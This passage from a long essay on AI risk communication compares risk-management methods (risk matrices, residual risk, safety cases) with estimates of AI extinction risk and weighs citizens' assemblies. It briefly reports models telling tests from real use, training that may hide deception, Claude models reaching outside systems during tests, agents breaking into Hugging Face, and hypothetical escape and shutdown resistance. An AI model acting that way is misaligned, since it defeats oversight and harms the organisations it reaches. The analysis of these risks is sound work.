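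Khlaaf and Myers West also object that the companies' promises contain no numbers. Engineers grade a safety function, such as an emergency shut-off, by how often it may fail when needed. In the scale Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce, the loosest grade allows up to one failure in ten and the strictest no more than one in 10,000. In the policies they examined, companies promised that their models would not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without defining a catastrophe or giving an acceptable probability. Khlaaf and Myers West also criticise how Google DeepMind used safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case should show that a system meets a limit already set, but the company's framework used safety cases to help set the limit.

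Khlaaf and Myers West cite Chauncey Starr on who should set the limit for acceptable risk. Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found quantitative risk analysis, held that in a democracy technologists should only measure risk, while society decides how much to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of doing both, and want legislatures, courts and civil society to take back the decision about how much risk to accept. They admit that this can take years or decades, which is a serious drawback when companies release new models every few months.

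De, Lima and Zou (2026) also treat corporate talk of safety as a way of gaining authority. *What is Safety?* examines how the wording of leading AI companies' public safety documents establishes who has authority, who is responsible and why readers should accept it.

The charge is strongest where anyone can check it, as with "red-teaming" or the missing numbers. It is weaker where Khlaaf and Myers West treat "AI technologists" as a single group that uses an arms race with China and the fear of extinction to speed up military adoption. Some company leaders have argued that way. But Coxon, Hinton and Bengio, who gain nothing from defence contracts, use the fear of extinction to argue for caution.

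### "Big bang, low bar"

Risk management also offers rules for acting before the evidence is conclusive. One is that worse failures deserve attention at lower probabilities. Huw Price, the philosopher who applied lessons from the *Challenger* disaster to AI, calls this "big bang, low bar" and wants it to be as familiar as "correlation is not causation".

Emergency doctors already work this way, testing many healthy people with mild chest pain because sending one person home with a heart attack is far worse than giving a hundred people an unnecessary test. Criminal courts lean the other way and acquit some guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones. Price takes these examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argues that scientists, like everyone else, should consider what happens if they are wrong.

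Price gives the rule in words, but simple cost-benefit reasoning turns it into a formula. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* that otherwise has probability *p*. The expected loss is *p* × *L*, so the precaution is worth taking when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C* / *L*

Say a carbon monoxide alarm costs £25 and works for a year, and that a bad leak would kill four people. If each death counts as a loss of £2 million, *L* is £8 million and *C*/*L* is about 1 in 320,000. The boiler's chance of a bad leak was 1 in 10,000, which is far above that threshold, so the alarm is worth buying. If the fault could cause at most £200 of damage, the same alarm would be worth buying only if the chance were above 1 in 8, because a smaller possible loss raises the probability needed to justify the same expense.

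The formula assumes that the precaution always works. If it only makes the loss less likely, *p* should be the reduction in probability. The mathematician Timothy Gowers reasoned like this when he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety. Gowers (2026) wrote in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if these mathematicians could cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. He didn't claim they could, and he admitted he didn't know how worried he ought to be.

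Price used the principle to criticize an editorial that the journal *Nature* published in June 2023, shortly after the Center for AI Safety's statement. In the headline, the editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI posed risks today, and they dismissed talk of existential risk as "fearmongering narratives". They also suggested that such talk helped technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price and Connelly (2023) first responded in *Nature and the Machines*, which called the dismissal "inappropriate and irresponsible". Both had led Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so they had a professional interest in the subject.

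They objected that the editors had too little basis for telling readers to set the danger aside, not that they had the wrong probability. Leading scientists in the field had raised the alarm, *Nature* had no comparable body of expertise on the other side, and an influential journal would need to be extremely sure before giving such advice. They also saw no reason why governments could not deal with present and future risks together, especially as decisions about one affect the other.

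The editors had a stronger case than this allows on one point, because public attention is limited. If warnings about extinction crowd out action on existing harms, the resulting harm belongs in *C*. The principle can therefore show that extinction deserves attention, but not how much of the front page it should get. It still doesn't support dismissing the subject as fearmongering.

Price uses commercial aviation to suggest a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten humanity. Assuming about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, he gets roughly one accident in every 10 million flights. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent is at least a million times higher.

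The comparison is crude because Price's figure is for a single flight and Hubinger's is for ten years. Starr's proposed limit for nuclear power is a better comparison. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, he thought nuclear power should expose nobody to more than about a 1-in-10,000 chance of death in a year, roughly what people accept in ordinary life. A 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years, spread evenly, gives each person about a 1-in-100 chance of death every year, a hundred times Starr's limit. Even if Hubinger's estimate were fifty times too high, the risk would still exceed that limit.

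### Pascal's mugging

A rule that takes small probabilities seriously is open to abuse. In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for £10 and promises to come back tomorrow with an enormous reward. The victim puts the chance of this at only one in a trillion. If the stranger raises the offer to £20 trillion, *C*/*L* (£10 divided by £20 trillion) is one in two trillion. That is lower than the victim's estimate, so under the formula the victim should hand over the money. In the same way, anyone who can describe a large enough disaster could block almost any technology. Price imagines NASA's Lawrence Mulloy raising this objection by asking his engineers whether they wanted him never to launch.

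Price accepts that this objection is reasonable and gives two answers. The first is that, in practice, people have to judge the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, and a stranger in the street has none. He also thinks the objection hardly applies to AI, because the proposed probabilities are "very far from tiny". Hubinger's estimate fits that description, as does the Delphi study's finding of a more than 5 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome for each of 24 risks, although such an outcome need not mean extinction.

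Price's reply works against the mugger, whose scheme depends on a probability close to zero. But an estimate can be large without being well founded, and Hinton, who has given some of the best-known figures, has said that nobody knows how to make one. The principle behind Price's reply comes from risk management, but applying it to extinction requires a probability, and those estimates have so far come largely from people who build or study AI.

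Risk specialists don't all accept the principle's use here either. In September 2026, Khlaaf told CNN that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Later that month, *Nature* ran an article in which she called the threat of extinction "fear-mongering". The journal's editors had used much the same word in 2023. She was far more concerned about unreliable AI in settings where mistakes kill people.

A prediction that AI will kill everyone within ten years is hard to falsify, because the only conclusive test is to wait. Engineers often face a milder form of this problem. They can't wait for a reactor to melt down, so they break the accident into steps, such as a pump failing and then its backup failing, and collect evidence about each. AI scientists could do more of this. For instance, they could describe how a model would have to escape its controls, obtain computing power and resist shutdown,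 and then test each step separately. That would partly meet Khlaaf's demand while keeping Price's low bar.

### Shaping the message or delivering it

Most of the arguments so far support the claim that risk specialists should shape what the public hears about AI risk. This is easily confused with the separate claim that they should deliver the message themselves.

Murray's three points would improve anyone's speech. In his 2025 essay, he tells AI developers and regulators to borrow from other fields but does not discuss who should speak for them. The safety engineer asks why safety engineers are not part of the discussion, and wants more people who understand both disciplines. Price wants national academies and scientific journals to have a public role because he thinks they can stand back from the noise and remind everyone of the basic principles. But his first rule for new risks is to listen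 to the experts who raise the alarm, and here he means scientists such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Kasirzadeh wants to bring safety engineers into a broad coalition.

Khlaaf comes closest to the second claim, mostly by example. She comments on AI risk regularly in the press, and in *Nature* she argued that AI companies should face independent oversight and real penalties, as airlines and banks do. The AI Now Institute reports that she told The Intercept that relying on companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. That is a strong argument for independent speakers, but they need not be risk specialists. She also endorses Starr's division of labour, under which risk specialists could say with authority how large a risk is, but not whether the public should accept it.

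A supporter of the second claim could answer that shaping the message is not enough. A risk specialist can improve an official report before it appears, but has no chance to edit a resignation post like Coxon's. If people hear from an untrained speaker first, the specialists spend their time correcting what that speaker said. However, nobody has shown that audiences would listen as closely to a reliability engineer.

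Risk-management specialists would not all give the same message as lead speakers. Khlaaf calls the extinction threat fear-mongering, while the engineer who works in both communities thinks existential risk and everyday safety should be discussed together.

### How much is new about AI

The engineer openly acknowledges that many safety professionals may be underrating what is different about advanced AI. Some assume their existing methods will transfer with little change, and some refuse to treat AI risk as a problem at all. Methods developed for a valve or an aircraft rely on knowing what the machine is for and where it will operate. But users find new purposes for a general-purpose model every day, and the model may behave differently when it detects a test.

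A specialist who is wrong about what the technology can do will assess the wrong dangers, however good the method. Khlaaf and Myers West, for example, wrote in April 2025 that the neural networks behind current models cannot solve tasks outside the data they learned from. That claim is hard to reconcile with the attack on encryption that Anthropic's models found in 2026.

Murray replies that the new features of AI are more manageable when taken one at a time. AI changes fast, but so do financial markets, where a company can lose millions in seconds. It has adversaries, as does computer security, where specialists measure a risk by analysing the attacker and the defences separately. The range of possible harms is very wide, but risk managers in large companies are familiar with that problem. Much of the damage would fall on people outside the company that caused it, as is usual with environmental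 risk. Because nuclear power technology changes slowly, he thinks it is a poor source of techniques for AI. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, believes AI companies could learn a lot from the nuclear industry. The two views are compatible if the lessons are about independent review and accountability instead of particular calculations.

The engineer's answer comes from work with autonomous machines. Designers of these machines learn to treat them like clever, stubborn children who follow instructions in the most literal and inconvenient way possible. They ask how a machine could meet every written requirement and still do something dangerous. AI scientists study the same failure, which they call specification gaming, where a system meets its stated goal in a way its designers didn't want. On this account, safety engineers have already encountered part of the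 alignment problem in machines much less capable than the ones that worry Hinton.

Kasirzadeh argues that safety engineering has always grown step by step. Early aircraft inspections became today's strict airworthiness rules through decades of learning from failures. That is a fair reply for most AI risks, including many very serious ones, but it works least well for extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from the accident. Murray's borrowed methods don't fully solve that problem, and he is a co-author of *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), which, as its title indicates, covers work the discipline still has to do. The engineer concluded that safety methods would not solve alignment, but that it would be madness to attempt alignment without them.

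## The case against any single profession leading

Even if AI scientists and risk specialists agreed on the exact chance that a new AI system would cause a disaster, someone would still have to decide whether its benefits were worth that chance. Neither profession's training supplies the answer. Supporters of shared leadership want the public to hear from both professions without either leading, because a lead speaker who calls a risk acceptable makes a value judgment for everyone exposed to it.

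Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger of the University of Edinburgh made this argument shortly before the 2023 Bletchley summit, when the British government was hiring technical experts for AI safety work. They asked, in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, which of those experts could judge what makes a harm to someone else "significant". They added that narrow expertise leads to factual mistakes. For example, car engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average man, and women died in crashes at much higher rates than men.

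### Why experts and the public rank risks differently

In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) asked three groups of laypeople and one group of experts to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Each person gave the least risky item a 10 and scaled the rest to match, so a rating of 200 meant twenty times as risky as that item.

The experts' ratings closely followed each activity's annual deaths, but the lay ratings did so only moderately. Two of the lay groups, students and members of the League of Women Voters, ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk, while the experts rated it much lower. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year. The Reactor Safety Study, a technical assessment of the time, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and that the odds against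 it happening in the next year were about two million to one. That is fewer than 0.002 expected deaths a year, which looks trivial to anyone who considers only the average.

Lay people were also judging other qualities, and saw the risks of nuclear power as involuntary, unfamiliar, uncontrollable and dreadful. The researchers could predict the League's and the students' ratings almost perfectly from how much people dreaded a hazard, how likely they thought an accident was to kill, and how many deaths they expected. None of these qualities helped explain the experts' ratings.

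Part of this disagreement was factual, and better information might have narrowed it. The rest was about how much a catastrophe should count beyond its average number of deaths, which no measurement can settle. For example, someone who fears advanced AI more than cars may know that cars kill more people every year.

However, the public doesn't always rank risks wisely. Ann Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions* describes a 1987 study in which experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency placed indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas, near the top of 31 environmental problems. In polls from about the same time, the public ranked radon much lower and worried most about chemical waste and water pollution. Better information would help a family that ignores radon because it seems undramatic more than a vote would.

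### Fischhoff's stages

Baruch Fischhoff, one of Slovic's co-authors, later wrote a history of the field's mistakes. Fischhoff (1995), in *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, described a series of strategies, each of which practitioners had hoped would be enough:

1. Get the numbers right.
2. Tell people the numbers.
3. Explain what the numbers mean.
4. Show people that they have accepted similar risks before.
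5. Show them that it is a good deal for them.
6. Treat them nicely.
7. Make them partners.
8. Do all of the above.

Each stage builds on the earlier ones. Experts at the first stage often say nothing in public because they believe they have the risk under control. If the risk later becomes controversial, people wonder why nobody told them.

Numbers alone don't solve the problem, partly because choosing what to count involves values. Suppose one hazard kills ten people who would each have lived another ten years, and another kills three children who would each have lived another seventy. The first is worse by number of deaths, but the second is worse by years of life lost, 210 against 100. Fischhoff therefore thought risk analysts could not avoid some responsibility for value judgments, even if they saw their job as purely technical.

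Comparisons with familiar risks can also backfire, because people consider benefits as well as risks. One manual for chemical plant managers warned in capital letters that using its own table of comparisons could severely damage their credibility. Hinton's analogy of a car with a 10 percent chance of rolling over has the same problem, although he meant to alarm people and the plant managers wanted to reassure them. People can choose a safer car, but some believe AI will bring benefits they can't get any other way.

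Fischhoff's group first mapped the scientific account of how a hazard arises, then interviewed people about what they believed, and wrote messages to fill the gaps and correct the errors. At the partnership stage, experts also ask the public early enough for the answers to affect the analysis. He thought the best outcome would be "fewer, but better conflicts" rather than an end to disagreement.

By this standard, the argument of September 2026 had barely reached the third stage. Hubinger and Huang each gave the public a number without showing how they got it.

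### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

In May 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria in northern England. Scientists said there would be no effect. Six weeks later the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. Scientists expected the ban to last three weeks, but the government then extended it indefinitely. Restrictions in some upland areas of the UK lasted 26 years, according to Anne Nisbet's *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*.

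The sociologist Brian Wynne, in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), used interviews with the farmers to work out what had gone wrong. The scientists had relied on observations of alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, so plants kept absorbing the caesium and sheep kept eating the plants.

The farmers didn't know the soil chemistry either, but they knew their land and animals. Officials advised them to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, which was so scarce that the flocks would have stripped it within days. Scientists also fenced sheep into plots to test whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would reduce contamination. The farmers warned that sheep used to open hills would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning and later quietly abandoned the experiment for that reason.

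Wynne mainly wanted to know why the farmers stopped believing the scientists. They lived beside the Sellafield nuclear complex, where the authorities had concealed much about a serious fire in 1957, and many suspected that Sellafield was the real source of the caesium. Scientists insisted that the ratio of two radioactive forms of caesium, which decay at different speeds, showed that it came from Chernobyl. They later admitted that only about half had come from Chernobyl and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. Farmers who blamed Sellafield alone were wrong too, but they had good reason to distrust confident denials. A farmers' union representative told Wynne's team that perhaps there was hope for the future "when a scientist says he doesn't know".

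Farmers, local officials and independent scientists eventually worked together, as Nisbet describes, but only after years of the top-down approach.

### Four functions and who can perform them

Shared leadership is easier to picture once the work is divided up. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a guide for organisations working on existential risk, lists four functions of risk communication. Its list does not assign them to professions, but the training of each group suggests a rough division:

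- **Informing** means helping people understand a risk. AI scientists are best equipped to explain what a model did and why, and risk specialists to explain how likely and how serious the harm is.
- **Changing behaviour** means persuading people to act in ways that reduce the risk. Risk specialists have experience of this in workplaces, but teachers, doctors and public health staff often know better what a particular audience can do.
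- **Building trust** means establishing the credibility of the institutions that handle the risk. Independent auditors and regulators can do this if their record deserves it, while an AI company's own scientists start at a disadvantage.
- **Enabling participation** means giving people procedures for discussing a risk, resolving conflicts and influencing decisions. Neither AI scientists nor risk specialists normally train for this, so it falls mainly to elected governments and to people who design public deliberation.

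The same guide explains why better information can't do all four jobs. It cites the risk researcher Ortwin Renn, who separates disputes about technical facts, about trustworthiness and about values. A company that publishes more test results may satisfy someone who wonders what its model can do, but it will do much less to satisfy someone who distrusts the company or thinks no private business should impose the risk.

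### What AI companies tell the public

In 2026, an advocate of public preparedness who was founding a society for AI risk communication complained that AI companies hardly address the public. The advocate said the companies talk far more about what their models can do than about the risks. When they do discuss risk, as in OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, they write to satisfy regulators, reassure partners and stay on good terms with government. The advocate challenged readers to ask five people around them what they knew about the incident.

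Asking five acquaintances is a weak test, and the advocate offered no count of what companies publish. Companies do discuss serious dangers in public, as in Amodei's essays, which anyone can read. But an essay about evaluators and training delays gives a parent or a hospital manager little to act on, and Coxon's posts, which reached a huge audience, were written by someone who had left. The advocate wants watchdog organisations to monitor how companies communicate risk, arguing that companies will take the task seriously only under outside pressure.

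The complaint also points to a conflict of roles. The guide uses a scheme from the researcher Ingar Palmlund in which different actors generate a risk, research it, inform the public about it and bear it. A leading AI company generates the risk, does much of the research and supplies much of the information.

### Bringing in other experts

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University proposes widening the group that manages AI risk. It starts with harm to people and works back to the causes, whereas many company evaluations start with a model's capabilities. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had contributed, along with the broken levee, to the deaths.

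Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, but that training can become less effective during very long conversations, and some users have suffered mental harm. Clinicians and the users themselves may know more about those conversations than the engineers do.

The essay recommends that policymakers map the people, organisations and technology that contribute to a harm before choosing where to intervene. Businesses and agencies that use AI would assess their own uses, outsiders with relevant expertise would join decisions about safeguards, and governments and companies would fund the research. The essay also objects that current rules leave companies too much freedom to decide how much *residual risk*, the risk that remains after safeguards, is acceptable. Including outside experts would reduce that freedom, but experts would still be deciding for other people.

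### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly tries to give ordinary people that decision, or at least a voice in it. Organisers choose members largely by lot, give them time to learn and deliberate, and ask for their recommendations. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls show only broadly what the public thinks of different proposals for regulating AI.

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses and received 734 completed questionnaires. Of those respondents, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. A draw then selected 40 people, weighted to bring the group closer to the population in age, sex, education and politics.

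The weighting corrected some of the bias from relying on volunteers, but it could not correct for the nine in ten people who never answered the questionnaire. People with higher education made up 44 percent of those who answered, 49 percent of the volunteers and 37.5 percent of the final group.

Members spent the first day learning about AI and then agreed on 20 proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, support for people changing careers, labels for human-made work, long-term funding for research and limits on AI systems' power to make decisions by themselves. The call for research funding deserves some caution because a university's AI centre ran the event. In the earlier questionnaire, 57 percent of respondents had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 percent for technology companies.

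Other countries have tried similar methods. The Belgian Federal Government convened a randomly chosen panel for three weekends during its 2024 presidency of the EU. In Ireland, a jury of 24 people met between September and December 2024 and called for strong legislation on AI in healthcare, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025).

The Swiss assembly showed that ordinary people can produce specific proposals about AI in four days. However, its five themes did not include how large a chance of catastrophe the public should accept, the question for which the case for public participation is strongest.

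In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) compare the AI race to a hunt in which everyone must cooperate to catch a stag, but each hunter is tempted to leave and catch a hare. All of them would prefer the stag, and they give up only when they stop trusting one another. Companies and countries might likewise slow down together if each believed the others would. Independent evaluators can help, but they will not reassure a rival government if companies bring them in and they judge by the companies' own risk thresholds. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of both companies and governments. Its independence might make it credible but would also leave it dependent on others to enforce its decisions.

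### Journalists as interpreters

Journalists can question all the other speakers and put their answers in plain language. They could, for instance, have asked Hubinger and Huang for estimates covering the same period. Specialist guidance can help them, such as Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, which explains why people fear a plane crash more than heart disease, though heart disease kills far more of them, and why uncertainty makes new technologies frightening.

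Journalists are more independent than company scientists, but their record is mixed. Fischhoff observed that they were often reluctant to use numbers at all, and coverage of the New York event presented three different arguments as a single rebuke of Coxon. Journalists too need help from people who understand the evidence.

### Slowness, accountability and false balance

Public deliberation takes time, and AI companies can release a new model in the meantime. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI in its first interim report (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*) and again in its second (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Supporters of an assembly can answer that people's views about acceptable harm probably change more slowly than the technology, so an assembly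 could set limits in advance and let experts check each model against them. This would work less well for a danger that nobody had foreseen.

Sharing the work may also leave nobody accountable. Banks have good reason to make one person responsible for each type of risk, and voters can't remove an assembly chosen by lot. But several groups can contribute to a decision while the law holds a named company officer responsible for safety and an elected government responsible for the limits. The groups would also have to agree beforehand who speaks in an emergency, when people want one clear instruction, as tenants do when they smell gas.

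The hardest objection concerns false balance, where an audience hears strong and weak evidence as if they were equal. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, accepted that technical decisions should draw on more than certified experts, but complained that sociologists had no principle for limiting who takes part. They warned that including everyone could lead to "technological paralysis". They regarded Wynne's farmers as experts through experience and stressed that such people form small specialist groups. On that reading, Cumbria is a reason to consult nurses about a medical AI system, but not to ask a random citizen whether the system works.

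Wynne (2008) replied that Collins and Evans, among other critics, had misunderstood him, and asked whether the real issue was expertise or the public's own concerns and meanings. The two positions are partly compatible. People can gain a say about the facts through knowledge and a say about what is acceptable through exposure to the risk, so an assembly need not give a weak scientific claim the same standing as a strong one. But questions of fact and acceptability are never completely separate, because experts make value judgments when they choose which harms to count. Citizens who join only after the experts have finished will have missed some of the decisions that matter to them.

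## How far risk-management methods work on advanced AI

Citizens can set a limit on acceptable risk, but the limit is useful only if someone can tell whether an AI system meets it. Engineers in oil refining, aviation and nuclear power routinely make that kind of judgment. If their methods also work on advanced AI, risk specialists have a strong claim to lead public communication about its risks. Otherwise, risk specialists who talk about extinction are guessing, much as AI scientists are.

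*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in December 2025, applies these methods to AI. MIRI is a non-profit that wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence. The engineer, who used to assess risks at the oil company ExxonMobil, writes in a personal capacity but shares much of MIRI's view, and thinks superintelligent AI would very probably cause human extinction. Even so, the engineer concedes that traditional risk assessment mostly fails when applied to the long-term effects of AI that is smarter than people.

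### The risk matrix

Refinery managers use a *risk matrix* to quickly rank the many things that can go wrong. It is a grid with probability along one side and severity along the other. Each step in probability is usually a factor of ten, so the rows might be 1 in 10 a year, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Severity runs from an injury that needs first aid to a death. The engineer's examples, with invented probabilities, include a valve that scalds a worker with steam (1 in 10), an ageing tower that collapses on bystanders (1 in 100) and a toxic gas leak that poisons an operator (1 in 10,000).

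Colours on the grid show managers how urgently to act. In a well-run American oil company, managers may tolerate an orange risk for a time if they have scheduled repairs and staff are watching it closely. If nobody can reduce a red risk, even temporarily, managers may shut down the whole plant.

The matrix works well under moderate uncertainty. An engineer who can't say whether a tower's yearly chance of collapse is 1 in 200 or 1 in 500 can still put it in the right square. But people disagree much more widely about the chance of extinction from AI. Jensen Huang's zero and Evan Hubinger's 10 percent would be far apart on the grid. A coloured square also looks the same whether the estimate came from fifty years of accident records or a poll of opinions. Ziosi and colleagues, whose February 2026 review lists the unsolved problems in managing risk from the most advanced AI, warn that numerical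 scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision.

### Inherent and residual risk

Engineers estimate both *inherent risk*, which is the risk without safeguards, and *residual risk*, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Suppose a heat exchanger has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of building up enough pressure to explode. A relief valve that fails to open one time in 100 cuts the annual chance of an explosion to 1 in 100,000. From these two figures, a manager can see how much the valve reduces the risk and how much danger the workers still face.

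The residual figure is the one to compare with a limit. The British nuclear regulator, for example, treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.

The engineer tried the same calculation for AI. An international ban on superintelligence might cut the risk of extinction by a factor of 10 to 100, and a huge investment in alignment research might cut it by another factor of 10. Starting from a 5 percent chance of extinction, the largest of these reductions would leave a risk of 1 in 20,000, still well above the three in a million that one Manhattan Project physicist would have accepted as the risk of igniting the atmosphere. The engineer says these reductions are guesses. But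 others can challenge them, and the engineer knew of no leading AI company that had published anything like an estimate of the residual risk from its own work.

### Evident and hidden failures

A driver notices a flat tyre almost at once, but may not find out that the spare is flat until it is needed. Reliability engineers call the first an *evident failure* and the second a *hidden failure*. Hidden failures often affect emergency equipment, so they make other accidents worse. For example, if the valve that should cut off fuel to a faulty furnace has jammed open, a fault that would have led to an expensive shutdown can cause a deadly fire.

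The usual remedy is to test the equipment regularly. Suppose a shut-off valve jams about once in 20 years and staff test it once a year. On average, the jam happens midway between two tests, so the valve stays jammed for six months before anyone knows and is out of action 2.5 percent of the time. Monthly tests would reduce that to about 0.2 percent.

This remedy assumes that the valve works the same way in a test as in an emergency. AI models can sometimes tell a test from real use, so their good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. The engineer was more worried about developers using the tests for training. Training a model to pass a test for deception may make it more honest, or it may make it better at deceiving without being caught, which would hide a failure that the test had revealed.

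A more ordinary kind of hidden failure occurred at Anthropic. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of the models' activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed another set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August and found a fourth incident, from January.

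Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan picked out. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but a failure had still gone unnoticed for about seven months, and the first search designed to find such failures had missed it. The final check also depended partly on a model from the same family as the ones under investigation.

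### The safety case

A safety case brings these ideas together in one argument. Imagine that a refinery must show that its furnace has no more than about a 1-in-10,000 chance of burning out of control in any year. Maintenance records show that the fuel supply goes wrong about once in 20 years. Monthly tests show that the shut-off valve is out of action about 1 time in 500. If the two faults are unrelated, the chance of both at once is

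1/20 × 1/500 = 1/10,000 per year.

Much of the value of a safety case comes from showing critics which claims to challenge. An independent reviewer can question any part of this one. For example, staff may have tested the valve only when it was cold, or the same power cut might disrupt the fuel supply and disable the valve, in which case multiplying the two numbers is a mistake. If the refinery went back to yearly tests, the result would rise to 1 in 800 and the case would fail.

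### The refinery, the spacecraft and extinction

The engineer then compared AI with risks that people already accept. Managers of a well-run refinery routinely accept, very roughly, up to a 1-in-10,000 chance of one death a year from any single source. An average American has about the same yearly chance of dying in a car crash. NASA accepts up to a 1-in-270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, and the actual failure rate of crewed launches is closer to 1 in 100. For extinction caused by AI, the engineer used the median answer from a 2023 survey of AI scientists, which was 5 or 10 percent depending on the question's wording.

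That survey is now out of date, since its respondents answered three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The 2026 Delphi study is more recent, but it covered catastrophes, which need not mean extinction, so its results can't simply replace the older figure.

The 5 percent is also a total, while the refinery's limit applies to a single year. To compare them, suppose that the 5 percent covers the next 20 years and that the danger is the same in each. If the yearly chance of extinction is *r*, the chance of surviving all 20 years is (1 − *r*)²⁰, which has to equal 95 percent:

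*r* = 1 − 0.95^(1/20) ≈ 0.0026

That is about 0.26 percent a year, or 1 in 390.

| Risk | Probability | Who would die |
|---|---|---|
| Highest single risk a well-run refinery routinely accepts | 1 in 10,000 a year (0.01%) | One person |
| NASA's limit for a crewed mission | 1 in 270 per mission (0.37%) | The crew |
| Extinction, if 5% is spread over 20 years | 1 in 390 a year (0.26%) | Everyone |
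| Extinction, if 10% is spread over 20 years | 1 in 190 a year (0.53%) | Everyone |

On these assumptions, each person's yearly risk of dying in an AI catastrophe would be about 26 times the refinery's limit. Spreading the 5 percent over a century instead lowers the yearly risk to 0.05 percent, which is still five times the limit. The 20-year figure is slightly below NASA's limit, but a space mission carries a few people who know the odds and have agreed to them.

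The gap is much larger when measured in expected deaths. The refinery's limit allows 0.0001 expected deaths a year, while a 0.26 percent yearly chance of killing eight billion people comes to about 20 million, or 200 billion times as many. If the limit shrank in proportion to the number of people at risk, the acceptable yearly chance of extinction would be 1 in 80 trillion, and nobody could show that any powerful technology met it. The same survey answer puts AI at anywhere from five times to 200 billion times the refinery's limit, depending on the calculation.

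That spread is a good reason not to quote any single ratio as a finding. The comparison is still useful because it shows how wrong the survey respondents would have to be for the risk to fall to a level that an ordinary industry would accept, though it gives no reason to think they were right. Refinery engineers usually have years or decades of records, but nobody has built a superintelligent machine, so there is no frequency to count. The engineer adds that the survey figure covers a whole field rather than one company's project, and that the comparison leaves out AI's benefits. The danger would also probably rise sharply around the time a company first built such a machine, so 0.26 percent may be much too high for next year and much too low for a later one.

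### Where the methods need changing

Risk-management methods work better on AI dangers that resemble existing dangers. Nuclear engineers use a *fault tree* to work back from an accident to its causes, and an *event tree* to work forward from an initial fault to its possible results. According to Ziosi and colleagues, researchers have begun to adapt such techniques to AI and have built nine risk models for cyberattacks. Each model breaks an attack into steps, estimates how the attack would go without AI, and then estimates how much AI helps at each step.

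In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment. AI can help them collect email addresses, write the malicious software and compose convincing messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year on small firms, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim £100,000. The yearly loss is £2 million. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3 percent, the loss grows to £6 million. Analysts would struggle to estimate any of these numbers exactly, but they can look for evidence in police reports and insurance claims, or run experiments on how much a model helps an attacker. They have no similar record of past incidents for loss of control over an advanced AI system.

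Even finding the dangers is harder with AI. In a hazard and operability study, a standard exercise in the chemical industry, engineers go through a process with prompts such as "no", "more" and "less". For a pipe, "more" leads to a clear question, such as what happens if the pressure rises. A general-purpose model has no comparable design to go through, because customers adapt it and build it into other products, and nobody has a full list of its uses. Databases of past incidents help a little, but most depend on voluntary reports, so they may be weighted toward accidents that drew attention rather than the most likely or the worst ones.

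Aviation regulators limit the probability of a disaster, whereas AI companies mostly set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they promise to add safeguards. For instance, a company may decide that a model able to give serious help with a biological weapon needs tighter protection. Capability is easier to test than risk, but risk also depends on what the model has access to. The same model is more dangerous when it can use a laboratory's equipment than when it can only answer questions, and a threshold based on ability alone would treat both cases alike.

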